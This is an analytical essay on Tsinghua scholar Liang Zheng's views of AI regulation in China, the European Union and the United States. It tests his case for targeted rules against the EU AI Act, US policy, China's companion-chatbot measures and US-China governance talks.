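# Liang Zheng on AI regulation in China, the European Union and the United States

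## Who Liang Zheng is and the three systems he compares

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and vice dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). He writes and speaks, often for foreign audiences, about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and cooperate on it. He defends China's approach and criticises how Western countries have organised international governance of AI. The European Union passed one broad law, the AI Act, in 2024. China has issued a series of narrower rules since 2021, while the United States has relied at the federal level mostly on executive orders and promises from companies.

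### His posts and his institute

Liang also directs a research centre on AI governance and is deputy director of another on Chinese science and technology policy, according to the author's note in *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025), a Chinese digest of one of his articles. Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*.

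Much of the institute's work is international. In July 2026, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Liang represented the institute in August at lectures on AI ethics for more than 300 competitors from around the world, and the institute held a session in New York in September during the UN General Assembly. The institute's website also lists an annual forum on AI cooperation and governance. Tsinghua held the 2026 forum in Hong Kong on 2 December with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore, 谢 (2026) reported in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* for the state news agency Xinhua.

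The institute also has a part in domestic policy. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan (2023) traced how an idea becomes a Chinese AI rule. A change in the world raises a problem, and Communist Party ideology frames it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and ministries turn some of the proposals into regulations, though the process is often less orderly. Sheehan places I-AIIG among the think tanks whose ideas feed into the rulemaking, and credits it with reports that draw on algorithm governance abroad to make recommendations for China. He also names four scholars as notable contributors to the debate, including Liang and Xue.

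Liang is therefore a participant as well as an analyst, though Sheehan's finding does not show that he wrote any particular clause. He may know at first hand the argument for a certain kind of Chinese rule, and he also has a stake in how the rule looks from outside. Sheehan found that Chinese scholars have fairly wide room to argue about AI regulation, but that few of them go against the party's ideology and that officials will not consider a proposal that contradicts Xi Jinping's expressed wishes. A reasonable inference is that if Liang does not mention a weakness in the Chinese rules, his silence is poor evidence that he sees none.

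### What he has said, and where

Liang has written and spoken widely on AI governance in Chinese and English, and Sheehan already counted him among the notable voices in July 2023. Five statements for audiences abroad, made between March 2024 and April 2026, give his views in English on regulation and international cooperation. The first is an interview for CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, which Guo (2024) wrote up on 4 March 2024. Tsinghua posted a copy, CGTN's *梁正:中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024), the next day. Liang argued in the interview that rules help the AI industry to develop. On 6 February 2025, Liang (2025) published an opinion article, *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, in the state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily. In it he complained of "exclusive circles" of Western countries and described China's alternative.

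Two statements from autumn 2025 are more about Chinese diplomacy than regulation. In China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025), an edited interview of 26 September, he welcomed a plan that Premier Li Qiang had just presented in New York to spread the uses of AI, especially in developing countries. On 3 October, CGTN's *Expert* (2025) carried his remarks from a television programme on the Global Governance Initiative, another Chinese proposal, which he praised for encouraging inclusiveness and balance. The latest of the five is a keynote of 17 April 2026 at an online conference that the institute ran with the Institut Barcelona d'Estudis Internacionals. According to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026), he described Chinese AI governance as increasingly institutionalised, systematic and "scenario-based",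 meaning tied to particular settings of use.

Of these, only the February 2025 article is a text he wrote for publication. The others reached the public through a reporter, an editor or his own institute's staff, so small differences in wording between them should not carry much weight. One useful difference is that the English article describes China as exploring a "flexible governance model", while the digest by 梁 uses 敏捷治理, agile governance. The term means regulation that officials revise often as the technology changes, with regulators, scientists and companies sharing information. The government's expert committee had already listed agile governance among its eight principles for AI in 2019.

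None of Liang's five statements directly compares the AI Act, US policy and the Chinese rules. The CGTN interview closes with a few lines on Europe and America, but the reporter wrote them and wrongly says that the European Parliament approved the AI Act in June 2023, when it had only adopted its position for negotiations with the member states. Other Chinese scholars do compare the three systems. In *全球人工智能治理的立法观察*, 孙 and 玉苏甫 (2026) contrast a flexible American model that favours innovation with a strict European one graded by risk and a Chinese one that weighs development and security together. Readers have to piece together Liang's comparison from separate remarks and check the date of each, because all three systems changed between the first statement and the last. In March 2024 the AI Act was not yet law and President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force.

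### Horizontal regulation and targeted rules

Most of the difference between the EU and Chinese approaches is between horizontal and targeted regulation. Horizontal regulation is one law that covers AI across most sectors and uses. Targeted rules, also called vertical regulation, deal separately with particular technologies or applications, such as recommendation algorithms or synthetic media. Sheehan uses the AI Act as his example of horizontal regulation and China's early rules as examples of vertical regulation, but he cautions that no real regulation is purely one or the other. His example is the Chinese rule on recommendation algorithms, which covers uses ranging from social media feeds to the software that sets expected waiting times for food deliveries. The AI Act also has separate provisions for one type of technology, the general-purpose AI model. US federal policy fits neither term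 well because so little of it binds companies.

### The European Union

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk that their use creates. 张, 王 and 徐 summarise these tiers for Chinese companies in *全球人工智能监管系列解读(二)*. The top tier consists of banned practices, including social scoring and AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause serious harm. The second tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the Act before they put it on the market. The third tier carries transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act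 adds no restrictions on the fourth tier, which covers all other systems, such as spam filters.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, so their developers cannot list in advance what customers will do with them. This makes them hard to regulate by use. The Act therefore regulates the models themselves, under rules that began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes where training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents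 to the authorities and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Act's bans took effect in February 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, with another year for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In autumn 2025, the European Commission announced that it would revise the Act. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that commentators thought pressure from the Trump administration contributed to the decision. Civil society groups that had worked to get the Act passed objected. The Commission's November 2025 proposal allowed the high-risk duties to start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The EU adopted delays and other changes in 2026. As of December 2026, the bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models apply, but most of the high-risk tier, the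 largest part of the Act, does not.

### The United States

US federal policy in the period Liang discusses began with voluntary safety commitments, which companies had no legal duty to keep. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. On 30 October 2023 Biden went further with an executive order, an instruction to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. Most of it set tasks for federal agencies, but it also used a law on defence production to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

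State legislatures had meanwhile begun to write AI laws. 刘 and 李 (2026) report in *2026全球AI立法大变局* that more than 20 states have such laws and that over 1,500 AI bills were before state legislatures in 2026. Trump signed an order against these laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order instead set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considers too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them.

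In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a single national approach and, as 刘 and 李 note, opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. Another executive order in 2026 was largely voluntary for companies. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of large models to report on safety and submit to independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless Congress passes a law like this, binding AI-specific rules in the United States come mainly from state laws, which remain in force until a court or Congress sets them aside.

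### China

China's first major binding rule on AI covers recommendation algorithms, which decide what users see in their feeds. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued it with three other bodies at the end of 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. Sheehan traces it to 2017, when the party turned against news apps that used algorithms instead of editors to choose stories. Controlling information is a central aim of this rule and the two that followed, but regulators added other aims after a public outcry over delivery riders' working conditions and during a campaign against large technology platforms. The final text restricts excessive price discrimination and protects workers scheduled by algorithms. It also lets users turn off recommendations and ask for an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests.

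The same rule created the algorithm registry, a government database that later rules also use. If an algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its developer must file information on how it is trained and deployed, including the datasets, and complete a security self-assessment. The public can see a shortened version of each filing. Developers must file for each algorithm rather than each product, so some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

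The next rule, on synthetic media, took effect on 10 January 2023. It covers text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters, which it calls "deep synthesis", a term the technology company Tencent promoted as a milder name for deepfakes. Providers must conspicuously label content that might mislead the public, register users under their real names and prompt them to get consent before editing another person's likeness or voice. The rule also requires content to follow the "correct political direction".

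Regulators had finished that text five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they soon judged it insufficient for chatbots. Their draft on generative AI, published in April 2023, required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that language models could not meet. After an unusually open debate among scholars, companies and officials, the government softened the text. The resulting interim measures, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempt research and development that does not provide services to the public. According to an April 2026 article in China Daily, the measures mainly target services and the security of their content, leaving room for work on the models themselves. Since the measures took effect, China has added detailed labelling rules for AI-generated content, in force since September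 2025, and, in April 2026, rules on AI companions.

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a draft of a general AI law for the legislature. Chinese scholars expected a horizontal law that would build on the targeted rules. The plan had slowed by April 2025, when Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature and dean of Tsinghua's law school, told a forum that there was no immediate urgency and was reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). China has since committed itself to more research on AI legislation and to moving the drafting forward, according to *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal that June. For now the country has no unified AI law and introduces a new measure for each technology or risk, an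 approach that lawyers there call "small incisions", according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

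## His case for China's targeted rules, tested against the EU and US approaches

### From a red line to "scenario-based" rules

Liang told CGTN in March 2024 that people in the AI industry already think they are developing too slowly and expect norms to slow them further. He answered this concern by saying that "if there is no such red line, the risk of its development is greater", as Guo (2024) reported in *Tech Talk*. On this view, standards help companies to develop better.

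He did not explain how. He may have meant that one serious accident would cost the whole industry the public's trust. Recent Chinese history suggests another reading, that companies unaware of a limit may learn of it by being punished. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Zhang describes how the authorities brought high-profile cases and imposed sanctions against technology companies in rapid succession between 2020 and 2022, and how this erratic policy put off investors. A published rule is easier to plan around than a sudden campaign if the rule is clear, but Chinese AI rules vary in clarity. A company can tell whether it has labelled a synthetic video, but it has to guess what officials will regard as the "correct political direction".

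In a February 2025 China Daily article, Liang wrote that China wants to balance development with security and holds that "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". He used the point to explain China's support for building AI capacity in poorer countries. Applied to domestic law, it would mean that a regulator should count lost growth as a harm to security when weighing a new rule. This is an inference, but it fits his April 2026 keynote, where, according to I-AIIG, he said that governance "requires a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention".

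Officials are supposed to keep that balance through flexible governance, shared with scientists and companies. His institute's summary of the 2026 keynote lists data security, algorithm regulation and ethical standards as parts of the Chinese system. The summary's term "scenario-based" suggests rules written for particular uses, but it is a paraphrase, and Liang does not defend targeted rules over a single law in his quoted words.

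The softening of the generative AI measures in 2023 is good evidence for the flexibility he describes. Kawashima, a law scholar at Kobe University, notes in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025) that the internet regulator alone published the strict draft, but seven bodies issued the final version, including the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry.

The wider record fits his description less well. 刘肖肖 and 杨国梁 (2025) analysed Chinese policy texts from 2017 to 2024 in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*. They found that hard legal rules dominated, softer instruments were lacking and top-down design took priority. They also recommended bringing the users of AI into the core of governance, which suggests that the shared governance Liang praises has mostly involved officials, experts and companies. Their study covers only texts, so it would miss informal bargaining like the bargaining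 that softened the 2023 draft.

### What the argument implies about Europe and America

In his five English-language statements, Liang does not judge the AI Act or any domestic US rule, and his open criticism of Washington is about how it treats other countries. What follows is therefore inferred from his position.

The red-line argument applies to the EU's approach as well as China's. The AI Act's bans are red lines, and Emmie Hine, a doctoral researcher in law and technology, noted in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis that European policymakers also argue that strong rules encourage innovation. The argument counts against the US federal government's reliance on voluntary commitments, because a company can abandon a promise when a competitor pulls ahead.

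His emphasis on development, by contrast, puts him closer to the US than to the EU. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) describes the Act as essentially a product safety law, meant to reduce the risks that AI systems pose to people. The Act includes help for small companies and provides for supervised trials, but it doesn't treat slow growth as a danger in itself. Still, University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that all three systems aim to weigh innovation against risk, though they differ in philosophy, institutions and priorities.

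Liang's best argument against the European method is flexibility. The EU needed new legislation just to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, whereas a Chinese ministry can issue or revise a measure without a parliamentary vote. But this flexibility weakens his first argument. A red line protects a company because the company can rely on it, and a company can rely less on a line that officials can redraw in three months.

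Two other Chinese scholars, 凌斌 and 马润艺 of Peking University, compare the three approaches directly in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025). They call the EU's model paternalistic control, the American one a night watchman's care and the Chinese one partner-style regulation, which they also find in Britain. If they are right, cooperation between regulators and companies does not depend on China's political system, and a country could adopt it without adopting Chinese rules.

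### An AI companion under the three systems

AI companions are chatbots built for long, emotionally intense relationships with their users. They make a useful test because the main harm, emotional dependence, builds up slowly and may not involve any illegal content. A survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven Chinese provinces found signs of dependence on AI in over 20 per cent, according to *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and European law.

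China's internet regulator and four other agencies issued measures on 10 April 2026 specifically for services that imitate a human personality to provide sustained emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service, study aids and work tools. Most duties fall on the provider, which must not flatter users excessively, induce emotional reliance, design the service to replace users' social lives or obstruct users who try to leave a conversation. The provider must also pass a security assessment when the service launches, after major technical changes and when the service reaches a million registered users. App stores must also review these services.

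The EU has no law of this kind in force. The AI Act requires an AI companion's provider to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but most users already know this. The Act's ban on manipulation applies only where a practice materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Roeingh argues that this wording suits a single bad decision better than months of growing attachment. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose AI models rarely help either, because companions tend to run on smaller models and the duties fall on the model's developer.

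European privacy law has done more. Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, and in April 2025 it fined the app's operator €5 million for an inadequate privacy notice and missing age checks. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships likely to make minors dependent. By default, a chatbot could not draw on a minor's earlier conversations. The proposal would do little for lonely adults, and the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

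In the United States, states introduced the first specific rules. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but neither prohibits designs that foster dependence. The Federal Trade Commission has general authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of AI companions on children. People can also sue after harm has occurred. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. Trump's order against state AI laws told officials to leave child safety laws out of their proposal for federal pre-emption, so those laws look safer than other state AI laws.

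| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding rule written for companions | In force 15 July 2026 | None; proposal of September 2026 | New York, November 2025; California, January 2026 |
| Reminders during long use | After two hours, for all users | None specific to long use | Every three hours, for all users in New York and known minors in California |
| Suicidal user | Provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | No specific duty in the AI Act | Provider must refer the user to a crisis service |
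| Minors | No virtual partners or other close virtual relationships; parental consent under 14 | Privacy law and general bans | California requires measures against sexually explicit material |
| Penalties | Fines up to 200,000 yuan (about €26,000); suspension of the service | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a practice the AI Act bans | Up to $15,000 a day in New York; private lawsuits in California |
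| Main gap | Unclear scope and weak age checks | Dependence that builds up gradually | Dependence itself, and users in states without such a law |

An Italian regulator used a horizontal privacy law against a companion app more than three years before the Chinese measures took effect, and two American states had targeted rules before China did. China was the first country with a dedicated national rule. Its regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect less than seven months later. The example supports Liang's claim that targeted rules can be fast, but it also shows that legislatures elsewhere can write them.

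In response to the measures, Tencent closed the companion service in its Yuanbao app on 30 June. On 15 July Alibaba's Qianwen ended its own immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. The measures do not ban companions for adults, so these companies gave up more than they had to, probably because the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" was unclear and providers had to decide for themselves when an assistant became a companion. If so, the episode weakens the red-line argument, because an unclear line drove companies out of a lawful business. The protection for minors is also incomplete. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" verify a user's age, and minors can get past China's national identity checks with someone else's ID.

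### Black boxes and compulsory restrictions

Liang's remarks about the models themselves are harder to reconcile with rules for particular uses. In the 2024 interview he called the internal workings of a large model a "black box" and said the model "may act against human beings". He described this as an uncontrollable risk, because science cannot yet explain the abilities that emerge in such models. He compared telling an alien form of intelligence what is good for it to talking to a monkey. Since communication fails, he said, people can only put the monkey in a zoo or restrict it.

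Liang's position does not require regulators to understand how a model works internally, just as a zoo can hold an animal that its keepers do not understand. Regulators could restrict what a model may do, or test its behaviour from outside. But these controls may come too late, because China's generative AI measures exempt research and development that comes before a public service. A model that acts against people could do so inside the company that built it, before it has any public users.

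The security assessment that many chatbots must pass before launch does assess the model, but indirectly. Its technical standard, first issued in February 2024, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time. The standard's list of risks covers political content, discrimination, commercial abuses and violations of personal rights. A model could pass despite having dangerous abilities that none of the questions tested.

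The AI Act comes closer to the compulsory restrictions Liang called for. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, whatever the model is for. Crossing the threshold also obliges the developer to test and secure the model. A code of practice that companies can use to show compliance lists loss of control among four risks they must assess. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules. But computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and the tests cannot explain a model's inner workings any better than Chinese tests can. In the United States the nearest equivalent is a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

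Chinese policy has been moving towards the risk that Liang described. The national cybersecurity standards committee has issued three versions of an AI safety governance framework since 2024. The second, issued in September 2025, grades risk by the setting and scale of use and by the system's capability, which concerns the model itself. ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance* contrasts this version with the AI Act's tiers. The third version followed in September 2026. That month, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats. In July, Xi Jinping had called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response to keep AI always under human control, according to a Xinhua commentary, which also notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law now covers AI.

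But the frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties of their own. On the danger that Liang called uncontrollable, European law currently imposes more specific duties than the Chinese rules he defends. He does not address this in the five statements, and the interview predates all three frameworks.

### The dispute over how well the Chinese rules work

Angela Zhang, who taught law in Hong Kong when she wrote her 2024 paper, doubts that the rules restrict much. She argues that the generative AI measures and several local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and serve mainly to signal to companies that the government wants growth. The Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. American export controls on chips give it even less reason. She expects leniency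 to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage and warns that regulation could lag until accidents happen. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, also calls the Chinese rules light-touch, but it cites her for this and adds no independent evidence.

Hine, writing before the AI Act passed, criticizes how China enforces its rules. She describes the rules as reactive and their application as spotty, and she notes that regulators seemed to have quietly relaxed the licensing of generative AI services. She argues that unused rules still matter because the party can use one as a "hammer" when a company threatens its control. In the crackdown that began in 2020, it used a 2008 antitrust law that it had not previously enforced. If Hine is right, where Liang's red line falls in practice depends on politics and can differ from where the text puts it.

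Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who defends the Chinese approach, accepts part of the description in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) and treats it as a strength. She writes that Chinese regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios", and that each rule builds on the last, as the labelling rules did. Xue Lan, Liang's dean and a leading theorist of agile governance, defended speed in a 2026 podcast interview with Kuo, in *Agile Governance*. He said that by the time officials have studied every gap and consulted everyone, the technology has changed, so they have to give up on being comprehensive. He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies in a game of cat and mouse.

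That partnership can speed up learning, but it can also give companies influence over the rules that bind them. I-AIIG, whose ideas feed into Chinese rulemaking, wrote a draft paper with Alibaba, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, on China's plan for global AI governance. The collaboration shows how close the experts and the regulated companies can be, though not that Alibaba influenced any rule. Xue's remarks on partnership leave open who would check that relationship.

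The companion measures, which came after both critics wrote, count against the broadest version of Angela Zhang's claim. They contain protections that neither the AI Act nor the two American state laws match, and they led three of China's largest technology companies to withdraw products. Hine's point about uneven enforcement is better supported. The withdrawals show that companies feared the rules, but not that regulators apply them consistently, and Maoxiang's loose age checks suggest gaps in enforcement. The highest fine in the measures is also only about 1/200 of the fine Italy imposed on Replika's operator.

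Whether reacting is good enough depends on the harm. A regulator that sees misleading deepfakes spread can require labels and limit most of the damage. Waiting is much riskier with a model that might escape human control, since the first observable case could be a disaster. Zhang Linghan's preference for observed risks is therefore hard to reconcile with Liang's warning about black boxes, even though both defend the Chinese system. Zhang presents the current rules as a stage toward a more comprehensive law, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reports that China intends to speed up its AI legislation.

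## Whether the three approaches converge or split global governance

### What Liang means by fragmentation

In March 2024 Liang told CGTN that the United States and some Western countries were excluding others from developing AI "in the name of so-called security and value". He said this created a high risk that international governance would fragment. In February 2025 he named three obstacles: Western countries had formed "exclusive circles" for ideological reasons, many developing countries lacked infrastructure and skilled people, and countries were competing to influence global standards.

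Liang uses "fragmentation" to mean divided forums and rival standards more than differences between national laws. *China's vision for global AI governance*, from another Tsinghua centre, the Center for International Security and Strategy, warns that separate national rulebooks could produce conflicting standards and duplicate compliance costs. The two problems can occur separately. Since August 2026 both China and the EU have required labels on some AI-generated content, so their laws have become more alike on this point even though China and the West have kept building separate organisations.

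Most of Liang's remedies involve international dialogue and building AI capacity. In the 2025 article he called for an open dialogue within the UN framework, help for poorer countries in building AI capacity, and the sharing of good practice. That September he told China Daily that countries should also cooperate on training people and on AI that respects languages other than English. At the April 2026 conference, according to I-AIIG, he called China and Europe highly complementary in autonomous driving and healthcare and wanted more dialogue between them on standards.

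### Arms control and climate change as precedents

In the 2024 interview Liang recalled that "we could all reach an agreement" on parts of nuclear arms control in the Cold War, and asked why the same could not happen with AI. The comparison supports the modest claim that rivals can accept limits without trusting each other or having similar laws, provided that both fear the same disaster. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed with Britain to ban all but underground nuclear tests. In November 2024 Biden and Xi made a small agreement of this kind about AI, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

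But China was not part of Liang's "all" for most of the Cold War. It condemned the 1963 test ban and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The two superpowers negotiated the main limits on their arsenals between themselves, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and supplier countries restrict exports of nuclear technology. Nuclear arms control is therefore also a precedent for the exclusive circles and export controls that Liang opposes in AI.

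Verification would be harder for AI too. Governments can count missile silos with satellites and detect test explosions with seismographs. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping app. Governments could try to count advanced chips, but they would still need access to learn how the chips were being used. Private companies also have a reason to resist limits, because they build most of the leading models and earn money from them.

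Liang uses the comparison with climate change to explain who has to take part. "You can't solve this problem without China," he said. China emits roughly 30 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so an agreement that left it out could not stop global warming. The argument partly applies to AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's July 2026 finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. An agreement without the United States would therefore cover less of this computing power than one without China.

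The climate record also suggests that broad participation comes with weaker commitments. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, partly because each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left it twice. Liang (2025), in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a Xinhua column separate from the five statements described earlier, complained that the existing consensus on AI governance was "fragile, weakly binding, and uneven in implementation". Bringing in more countries could make that problem worse. AI risk also differs from warming, which depends on total emissions. A climate treaty therefore helps even if some small countries stay out, whereas a single AI developer might cause a catastrophe with one model.

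### Who is excluded, and from what

Liang's charge covers both access to technology and seats at meetings, and it is stronger on technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it moved to tighten the limits again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Shortly before that, it ordered civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). US officials cite security, as when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. Their reasons may be good, but the measures still exclude Chinese companies.

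The evidence from international forums is more mixed. Liang said in March 2024 that the British AI safety summit "must involve China". China had already taken part in the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, sending a vice-minister and signing the declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. On the second day, a smaller group of governments without China discussed testing new models with the companies that build them.

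The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, fits his charge better. These institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. The founding members included Kenya and Singapore as well as Western countries, Japan and South Korea, but not China. China had no direct counterpart until February 2025, when it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that it gave foreigners a way to work with China on AI safety. That weakens any practical case for leaving China out of technical exchanges, though governments may still worry about revealing how they test models.

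Tanner and colleagues describe the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Industry minister Li Lecheng led China's delegation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Vision Shines in Global AI Governance* (2026), while the United States took part only at working level.

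The consultations before the meeting also supported Liang's emphasis on capacity, as governments ranked capacity-building first, though most other groups put safety first. The meeting was mainly for discussion, and the UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN dialogue therefore meets his demand for openness, but it is not evidence that an open forum can produce binding rules.

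### What the US–China talks have produced

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that Trump and Xi agreed to a new government dialogue in Beijing in May 2026.

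China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said he had discussed an emergency line with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and wanted to work on protocols for risks such as AI agents that escape control, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported.

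During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments formally agreed to the dialogue and to a channel for AI incidents, with another round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They used different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a Chinese one about an AI dialogue.

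Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue due that month.

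The talks have thus produced an alert channel and a principle about military AI, but no common rules for companies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, although analysts saw the working groups as a useful way to keep disputes from escalating. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support yields "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models and set thresholds.

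The talks support Liang's view that rivals can discuss AI risks. They also show that Washington no longer excludes China from every important conversation on AI safety, though a dialogue between two powers leaves out all other countries. CISS also faults Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which let the United States shape many of the proposed topics. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Given that disagreement, even a well-run bilateral dialogue is unlikely to lead soon to the UN-centred system that Liang wants.

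### China's own bid for influence

Liang treats rivalry over standards as an obstacle and presents China's proposals as a way to overcome it. In October 2025 he told CGTN that China's Global Governance Initiative could help build a system that is "not about winners or losers". In his Xinhua column, he makes a similar case for the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025. He counted 20 uses of "global" and 16 of "international" in the plan, and contrasted it with an American one that sought stricter export controls and less influence for certain countries in international bodies. The plans do differ in tone, but word counts are poor evidence of how a government will act.

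China's actions look more competitive. On 16 July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Tanner and colleagues describe China's ambition as building an "alternative institutional structure". Speakers at an expert meeting they summarise noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and saw the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments. Western absence doesn't prove that China excluded anyone. But proposing and hosting the organisation gives China influence it would not have in a UN body, and the organisation adds another forum to a system that Liang already calls fragmented.

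Some Chinese commentators state this aim openly. A writer in China Daily, not Liang, urged China to do more to shape "the governance language around AI itself" and argued that such narratives affect whose standards gain authority. The United States is also competing through its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Several experts at the meeting feared that the two groupings together would deepen the division between American and Chinese camps.

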